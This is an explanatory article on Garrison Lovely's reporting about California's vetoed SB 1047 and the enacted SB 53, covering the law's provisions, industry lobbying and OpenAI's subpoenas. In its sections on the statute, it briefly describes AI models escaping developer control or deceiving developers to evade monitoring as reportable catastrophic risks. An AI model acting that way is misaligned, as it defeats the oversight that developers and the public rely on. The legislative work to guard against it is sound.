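# Garrison Lovely's reporting on SB 53, California's AI transparency law

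## Lovely's earlier reporting and the road from SB 1047 to SB 53

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. It requires their developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and his office presented it as a way to build public trust in AI while innovation continued (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced SB 1047, a broader bill by Wiener that would have made developers liable for some disasters. Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024.

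Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, covered the fight over SB 1047 closely. He writes a newsletter named Obsolete and has reported for The Nation, Jacobin, Nature, Bloomberg and other outlets, according to The Nation's author page *Garrison Lovely*. In a January 2024 cover story for Jacobin, a socialist magazine, he argued that people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about extinction share a stronger opponent in the tech industry. His book *Obsolete*, which argues against the AI companies' attempt to build machines that could replace human workers, came out in 2026. His longer arguments about Californian AI legislation concern SB 1047. His known writing about SB 53 consists of short social media posts, and none of his newsletter posts from between October 2025 and September 2026 has the law in its title.

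### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 dealt with how companies build AI systems, while many other state AI bills dealt with what the systems produce, such as misinformation or discriminatory decisions. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, the bill called for companies to take precautions before training and before release against "critical harms", including the spread of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more computing power than any model then known.

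The developer of such a model would have had to run safety tests, as MPR News (2024) reported, and submit a safety plan to the state attorney general. It would also have needed a way to shut the model down, but *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that this applied only to models the developer directly controlled. The Decoder reported that outside auditors would have checked the safety protocols. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required cloud providers to identify their customers. It also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, credits that idea to the progressive nonprofit Economic Security Project Action.

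The bill would have enforced these duties through liability. A developer could have owed damages and further penalties if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards fell short of industry best practice or government standards. Lovely thought the whole dispute stemmed from this liability. In his Jacobin article *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), he wrote that the industry "especially doesn't want to be liable for harms caused by its AI models."

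SB 1047's supporters weakened the bill in August 2024, hoping to avoid a veto. Lovely described the changes the day after they appeared, in a newsletter post titled *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent their models from causing a catastrophe, rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that they would not. The amendments also removed a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, although the bill would still have created a Board of Frontier Models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The attorney general could now seek civil penalties only if a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Under the earlier text, a company that skipped the required precautions could have faced penalties even if its model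 had harmed nobody.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had asked for that last change above all. Lovely, who noted that he is not a lawyer, thought it weakened the bill less than it seemed to. He agreed with the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen that company lawyers would probably scare most firms into complying anyway. Their guess was never tested because the bill was vetoed.

### Lovely's case against the industry

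Lovely's main article on the bill, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, appeared in The Nation on 15 August 2024, shortly before the Assembly voted. It argues that AI companies wanted regulation only in the abstract. Their leaders had warned that AI might end humanity and had called for rules, but they found an actual bill premature or badly designed. Lovely explained in *My article in The Nation* that he centred the piece on how industry responds to attempts at regulation. He drew on conversations with more than a dozen people.

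Lovely began with evidence that none of the major developers supported the bill at that point. Google and Meta opposed it openly, and OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law. TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, campaigned against the bill. Anthropic came closest to support, offering to back the bill if it was extensively amended. After the August changes, it wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but did not endorse it.

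Lovely was harshest about the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), whose founders and partners he said had "brazenly lied" about the bill. He compared their claims with its text. They complained that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, but the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty." They spoke for small start-ups, but the bill would not have applied to a start-up unless it spent $100 million on a single model. They also warned that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, models that anyone may download and modify. Wiener answered that he had never meant the requirement to apply to such models, and he amended the bill to make that clear.

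The Brookings Institution commentary *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) supports much of this. It lists provisions of the bill that opponents had misdescribed, including the confidence threshold, the shutdown requirement and the range of developers covered. The charge of lying is harder to support because it depends on what the partners believed. They may also have had a valid concern about open source at first, since Wiener saw a need to amend the text.

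Opponents also made arguments that did not rest on a misreading. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". An industry lobbyist told Lovely something similar, contrasting AI with the airlines, which have established best practices. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and the founder of an AI start-up, argued in an op-ed that the bill would harm American innovation, as Fortune (2024) recounted. TechNet and other trade groups wanted to wait for federal standards.

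The lobbyist objected that California would judge firms against best practices that the field had hardly begun to work out. Lovely conceded that nobody yet knows the best way to build powerful AI safely, but replied that the companies were cautious only about regulation, while racing each other to build more powerful systems. Republicans had promised to block federal legislation, he added, and a letter against SB 1047 from eight Democratic members of Congress persuaded him that many Democrats would do the same. These are fair grounds for doubting the companies' sincerity, but they do less to answer the lobbyist's objection.

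### Polls, donations and lobbyists

SB 1047 still needed Newsom's signature, and Lovely's next long article covered the effort to stop him from signing. The American Prospect published the article in late August, on the day the Assembly passed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had been promoting a poll in which 46 percent of likely voters opposed the bill, 28 percent supported it and 26 percent were neutral. Lovely obtained the poll question, which described a law that would create a state agency to decide how companies may develop AI, could cost "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars in fines, and might push employers out of California.

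A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told Lovely that the poll question was "really badly biased". The Chamber's Denise Davis replied that it came directly from the bill's language and pointed to the passages on penalties. Davis was right about the penalties, and the bill still provided for a new agency when the poll was conducted from 9 to 12 August. But the question's reference to small start-ups had no basis in the bill, given its $100 million threshold.

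The polls showing support for the bill also came from interested parties. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, measured support at 59 percent in July, 65 percent in early August and 70 percent later that month. A poll commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, showed 77 percent. Lovely addressed this problem in *Californians want controls on AI* (2024), a column for The Guardian. His best evidence was a September survey in which 62 percent of Californians still favoured the bill, although one of its opponents had helped to test the survey's arguments against it.

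Lovely also examined donations to Lofgren, who had organised the congressional letter, and to the next two signatories, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley. Using OpenSecrets donation records, he added up what each had received from their top 20 contributors over their careers. About $2.7 million came from leading AI companies and AI investors, and another $1.5 million came from software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill. Together, this $4.2 million made up nearly half of what those top contributors had given. Google accounted for almost $1 million.

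These sums include gifts from the companies' employees as well as the companies themselves, and they cover careers that began long before SB 1047. They show that the three had long-standing ties to the industry, but cannot prove that the money led to the letter, which Lofgren's views on the science might explain equally well. In The Guardian, Lovely shortened the finding to more than $4 million "from the industry", without distinguishing AI firms from other software companies.

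Lovely's account of the lobbyists is more direct evidence of a campaign aimed at Governor Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, at whose birthday party Newsom had broken the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, had hired a lobbyist with close ties to the governor, its first formal lobbying in California. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Lovely pointed to her household's holdings in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, worth between $16 million and $80 million in 2023. Her spokesperson told him that she "does not own any stocks" and had no prior knowledge of the transactions. The Prospect also corrected the article, which had wrongly suggested that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz saw the Chamber's poll data early.

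### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also said it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. Axios, in *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), quoted his complaint that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". He added that regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

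Lovely mocked the point about size in his Jacobin article. If large and small models can both be risky, he asked, "so we shouldn't regulate either?" The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out on thezvi that Newsom had written that safety protocols "must be adopted", yet SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to adopt some.

In his August newsletter, Lovely wrote that a veto was possible and that the industry was counting on one. The legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979. He also expected no major AI company other than Anthropic to back the bill, but Elon Musk, who leads xAI, endorsed it less than two weeks later. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Lovely attributed the decision to industry pressure. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* took the same view, as did *AI Safety Newsletter #63* from the Center for AI Safety, which had a stake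 as a co-sponsor of the bill. The lobbying is well documented, but its effect on Newsom is an inference, because a governor who sincerely believed the reasons in the veto message would also have vetoed the bill.

### The Working Group report and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom asked Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to help California work out a better approach, according to a December 2024 update from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Lovely had accused Li of repeating in Fortune Andreessen Horowitz's misleading claims about SB 1047 without disclosing that the firm had backed her company.

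The group issued a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report offers legislators principles rather than a bill. Its abstract calls the approach ["trust but verify"]: companies go on developing their models, and the state makes sure that outsiders can learn enough to check what the companies claim. KQED reported in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* that the group called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections. Senator Wiener's office said in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the duty to report the most critical safety incidents also came from the group.

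These recommendations did not include liability for catastrophes, the part of SB 1047 that Lovely thought the industry feared most. No known article by Lovely discusses the report, so it is unclear whether he saw the omission as a concession to the companies.

Wiener had already introduced his new bill by then. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates its introduction to 7 January 2025 and its first amendment to 27 February. At that stage it was largely a whistleblower bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and it also revived the plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. On 8 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener filed amendments that turned it into a transparency bill for large AI developers, and he announced the expansion that week.

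Accounts differ on whether the legislature passed SB 53 on 12 or 13 September, because the last votes fell on either side of midnight. The Assembly approved the bill on Friday 12 September by 59 votes to 7. The Senate then had to accept the Assembly's changes, which it did by 29 votes to 8. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) dates that vote to 13 September, and Ha's *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* (2025) places it early that Saturday morning. The bill reached Newsom on 23 September, and he signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

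## What SB 53 requires and what it dropped from SB 1047

SB 53 lets AI developers decide how to make their models safe, but the largest of them must publish their plans and keep to them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that examined the bill, said in July 2025 that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" and "then they will have to follow them" (Bloomberg Law, *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025). Under SB 1047, a court could also have judged whether the precautions were good enough.

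### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and any later training that refines the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory that belongs to a high-revenue company counts as large.

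Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against protected whistleblowers. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and run an anonymous channel for staff concerns.

Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to using revenue at all, arguing that a small company can also build a risky model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the Working Group report had used to make the same point.

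The thresholds may become outdated quickly. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions, but only the Legislature can change them. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the computing threshold by regulation, and an early draft of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power.

### A new model, from framework to release

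Under SB 53, a large frontier developer preparing a new model must have a frontier AI framework on its website that applies to the model. The framework must describe how the company decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. It must also explain how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and responds to incidents. Finally, it must cover the risk from models that the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

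The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
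- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. A fall in share prices does not count towards the $1 billion.

Within these topics, the company sets its own standards. The law prescribes no test or acceptable level of risk, so a company with lenient thresholds could comply. But the law does require a company to follow its own framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company whose review finds nothing to change doesn't have to update the framework, although the law firm ZwillGen (2025) described the requirement as a duty to update it annually.

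The company may use the model internally before releasing it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own, it must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in July 2025 would have required companies to publish these assessments, but the final law keeps the summaries confidential. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers can submit them through an online portal, which also takes incident reports.

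The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. Every frontier developer must include the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model, can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must generally explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

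### Reporting incidents

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Two are loss of control over a model and unauthorised access to its weights, if either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This last kind counts even if no harm results.

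A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that such authorities can respond faster, and that the developer must still file its ordinary report within 15 days. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the state does not have to review these reports.

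The July draft would have made any theft of model weights reportable, but under the final law a company need not report a theft that has hurt nobody. The public will learn little about individual incidents, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the yearly summaries that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027 will contain only anonymised, combined information. The office or the Attorney General may still share the reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

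### Penalties

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Some accounts give $10 million, a figure from an earlier draft. A large frontier developer can be fined for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, making a prohibited false statement, or breaking its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the fine. The National Law Review also gives the $1 million limit and notes that private parties cannot sue over these duties.

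The fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

The state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, expected enforcement to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. It could not absorb these costs without new funding, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The estimate includes work on incident reports, so it may date from drafts that would have sent those reports to the Attorney General.

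### What SB 1047 would have added

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed its first duties before training began. The table compares the bill's final text with the enacted SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess each model before use or release; no release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Large developers publish how they assess risk and summarise the results; no set tests and no ban on release |
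| Shutdown | Ability to shut down promptly any model the developer controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Liability | Attorney General could seek damages, plus penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations | Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| Incident reporting | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
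| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Public computing cluster | Plan due by 1 January 2026, if funded | Plan due by 1 January 2027, if funded |

The largest change concerns liability, which Lovely saw as the root of the fight over SB 1047. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the vetoed bill could have imposed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. Under SB 53, a company that carefully follows a weak framework owes no fine even if its model causes a disaster. Victims can still sue under other laws, because SB 53 preserves existing rights and remedies.

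SB 53 contained an audit requirement for a few weeks. On 16 July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to require yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The same amendments would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, without requiring them to keep that ability.

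Amendments in early September removed the audits. Bauer-Kahan explained in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) that the amendments changed the bill so much that it had to return to her committee for another hearing on 11 September. In its analysis, the committee attributed the cuts to opponents' concerns and noted that the audits had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

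SB 53 keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, almost intact, but does not provide for building it. The law provides for a 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts to design a state-owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California. The consortium must estimate the platform's cost and propose who should be allowed to use it, and it dissolves after delivering its report. All of this depends on state funding. The Government Operations Agency estimated that the planning alone would cost $2.5 million, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

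### Whistleblower protections

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from punishing "covered employees" who report serious dangers, and from using a company rule or contract to silence them. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The employee can report this to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the general public. Companies must inform covered employees of these rights, either through workplace notices or in writing every year.

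A large frontier developer must also let covered employees report concerns internally and anonymously. A good-faith belief is enough to use this channel. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. If the employee wins, the court can make the company pay their legal fees.

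### The dispute over the late amendments

The July draft protected all employees and outside firms that helped a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press reported that amendments between 2 and 5 September had limited the protection to employees in safety roles. Outside testers and auditors also lost protection, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had pointed out before the final vote. The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, which had both backed the bill, told the Public Press that they regretted the narrowing.

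Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton University, had criticised the definition two months earlier in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025). She welcomed the internal reporting channel and the duty to inform staff of their rights, but thought the limits on who may report, and on what, would discourage people with reasonable concerns. She also found the remedies unclear, since SB 53 does not mention back pay or damages, which other whistleblower laws often provide. She compared SB 53 with a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors and require no minimum level of harm.

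The criticism of who qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections is sound. An older California law still protects employees outside safety roles if they report a violation of the law, including of SB 53, but they lack SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

The San Francisco Public Press went further and reported that, except for predicted catastrophes, the law protects employees only after someone has been hurt. The enacted text does not support this. The list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, determines which employees qualify for protection, not what they may report. A covered employee can report a catastrophic risk before anything has happened, or a violation of SB 53 that has harmed nobody. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would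 cause, but the law requires reasonable cause to believe, not proof.

The threshold for whistleblower protection is still high. SB 53 protects an employee who fears that a model could kill 20 people only if the company has violated the law.

When the Public Press asked Wiener in November whether the law protected employees who spoke up before harm occurred, he replied, "I think it would be before or after," which is close to the law's text. He also called it "a very bold new step" to protect reports about practices that break no law. The Public Press answered that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and a California law for health care, had protected such reports for years.

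Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the narrower definition. He argued that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly against the companies, and that the sponsors had to weigh public safety against the companies' concern for their trade secrets. His argument supports limiting what people may disclose and to whom, which SB 53 already does, but it is a weaker reason for giving an outside safety tester less protection than an employee doing the same work. Wiener told the Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late changes, and in November he said he had no plans to update the law.

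## Where the AI companies stood and what Lovely reported about their lobbying

The AI industry resisted SB 53 less openly than it had resisted SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the bill, Meta gave it qualified praise, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by joining other safety schemes. Most of the public opposition came from trade groups. Lovely, who was busy with his book, commented on OpenAI's tactics in a social media post in October 2025 and at length in his newsletter in September 2026.

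### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, days after amendments removed the audit requirement and cut the maximum fine. Anthropic (2025) said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

Anthropic's main argument was that a duty binding all leading developers would keep competition from weakening their safety practices. Anthropic and others already published safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, but as models grew more powerful, a company might cut back on safety work or disclosure to keep up with its rivals.

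Anthropic also said that the threshold of 10^26 operations might miss some powerful models, that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. The September amendments had just made the rules harder to update by removing the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered.

In May 2025, Lovely reported that Anthropic had released a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet. SB 53 partly addresses that problem by making such promises enforceable, although a developer may still loosen them openly.

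### OpenAI, Meta and the trade groups

In a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the governor to count a developer as compliant with California's requirements if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified, because it had announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lehane argued that overlapping rules would slow American companies in competing with China, and that federal agencies had security expertise that states lacked. He made the request seven weeks before SB 53 became law, although The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* places it afterward.

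The exemption would have removed much of the bill's substance. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* explained that the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks and model documentation, but not to publish them in full. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI until 2024, called the letter's appeal to federal leadership disingenuous because OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected the company just wanted fewer bills.

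OpenAI got a small part of what it wanted. The Office of Emergency Services may accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of California's if they address catastrophic risk and are at least about as strict. Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53 and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmony with federal standards. Joining a voluntary scheme does not excuse a company from publishing a framework.

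Meta spokesperson Jim Cullinan said the company supported regulation that balanced safeguards with innovation. He called SB 53 "a step in that direction" with room for improvement, according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. Meta had just launched its own California super PAC, a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July to ask for their views, and most executives stayed neutral in public, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*. But Transformer heard that industry representatives complained in private, mostly in Wiener's office, that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws.

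The trade groups put similar complaints in writing. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and their joint letter appears in the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Besides the revenue threshold, they objected to:

- a fine of $1 million for what might be a "paperwork error", with no 60-day period in which to correct it;
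- quarterly summaries of internal risks, which hackers or foreign governments might steal from the state;
- special whistleblower rules for one industry, based on a danger that people could interpret differently;
- uncertainty about who is responsible when an unrelated company modifies a model.

They also thought 15 days was too short to establish the facts of an incident, but the bill let developers amend their reports later. The worry that summaries could be stolen is harder to dismiss, since the bill required the state to protect them but didn't specify how.

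Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. These groups let companies resist it without using their own names. But membership is weak evidence of a company's view, since Anthropic belonged to TechNet too.

### The subpoenas

One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, at his home with a subpoena for documents from OpenAI. Encode, a sponsor of SB 53 with three full-time employees, was also subpoenaed. The San Francisco Standard covered the subpoenas in September, but Calvin did not share the details until 10 October, after Newsom had signed the bill. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* that Calvin had not wanted a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits.

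The subpoenas came out of a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against the company. Encode was not a party to the suit, but it had filed an amicus brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, published the nine requests, and Mowshowitz reproduced them in *OpenAI #15*. Several concerned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and any money or advice they had given Encode. Others were broader, asking for the name of every funder and the amount given, everything Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI. Calvin said this meant handing over private messages with legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees.

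Calvin alleged that OpenAI had used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics while the legislature was still debating SB 53. He said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it, and was not behind the bill. Encode refused to provide the documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied.

Kwon answered that Encode had sided with Musk and not disclosed all its funding, which raised fair questions about whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation, and said that deputies often serve papers as a second job and that this one had phoned ahead. "We did not oppose SB53," he wrote, saying OpenAI had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards. When critics pointed to the request for documents about the bill, he replied that lawyers usually ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower request.

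Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, disputed that this was routine. He wrote that companies very rarely subpoena a nonprofit for filing an amicus brief, and that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. He knew of three other subpoenaed groups that had filed no brief but had campaigned against the restructuring. Page had opposed the restructuring himself, working with several of the groups on a letter against it. Futurism, citing NBC News, reported that at least seven nonprofits had been subpoenaed.

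The published requests show that OpenAI sought Encode's communications about SB 53, but not why it wanted them. OpenAI's subpoena to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did not mention the bill, which suggests that the restructuring was the larger concern. The journalist Timothy Lee thought that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, but Kwon's later defense of the requests makes that explanation harder to accept.

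Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly the same day. Writing in a personal capacity, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he said "this doesn't seem great". He thought OpenAI could contest Musk's claims and engage with SB 53 in better ways, and that it must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He did not give his opinion of the bill itself.

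Lovely responded to Achiam in a Bluesky post that is preserved on a mirror site. He wrote that Achiam had spoken out against OpenAI's use of subpoenas "to intimidate and disrupt political opponents", and that a surprising number of ordinary employees "have no idea what their leadership is doing to kill regulation".

The first sentence is stronger than what Achiam wrote. He warned that OpenAI must not even seem to target "the little guy", but he did not accuse it of intending to intimidate anyone. Lovely gave no evidence for the second claim, though Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, suspected the same. Some employees did know about the lobbying. After Lehane's letter became public in September, one of them wrote in a private post on X that the company's recent statements were concerning.

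### Lovely's thesis after SB 53

Lovely argued in 2024 that AI companies want regulation until someone tries to regulate them. Anthropic is the clearest exception, because it backed a specific bill with penalties before the Assembly voted, though it said the bill mostly required what it was already doing. OpenAI fits the thesis better, because it sought a way out of what were mostly disclosure requirements. But when Lehane wrote to Newsom, the bill still included audits and fines of up to $10 million, so the letter doesn't show what OpenAI thought of the final text.

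Companies had called SB 1047 badly designed, and they may have reacted more mildly to SB 53 because they thought it was better. Or, as Lovely's emphasis on liability would suggest, they may have done so because SB 53 had dropped liability. The trade groups' letter slightly supports Lovely's explanation, since the groups still opposed the bill after it had lost both liability and audits.

### The push for federal pre-emption

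Companies that disliked state laws could also ask Congress to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* (Lovely, 2025) investigates the plan and compares what the companies requested in their submissions on President Trump's AI Action Plan. Google wanted a single national framework, and Meta wanted to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda. OpenAI wanted to replace state laws with a framework that was "purely voluntary". OpenAI's proposal is better evidence for Lovely's thesis than anything the company did over SB 53, because it would have left no binding rules in place of the state laws.

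Anthropic did not ask for pre-emption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" because it would block state laws without a federal plan to replace them. Fortune (2026) described the company's strategy after SB 1047 as backing safeguards state by state. An industry lobbyist told Lovely that the ban came from Andreessen Horowitz and was something of a "fluke", though the larger companies wanted it too. A consultant to the ban's opponents described OpenAI's lobbying against state safety rules as "pretty tame" compared with Meta's and Andreessen Horowitz's. Lovely later judged OpenAI's lobbying more harshly.

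The final version of the ban applied only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding, so California could have kept its AI laws by declining the money. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on 1 July, while SB 53 was before the Assembly.

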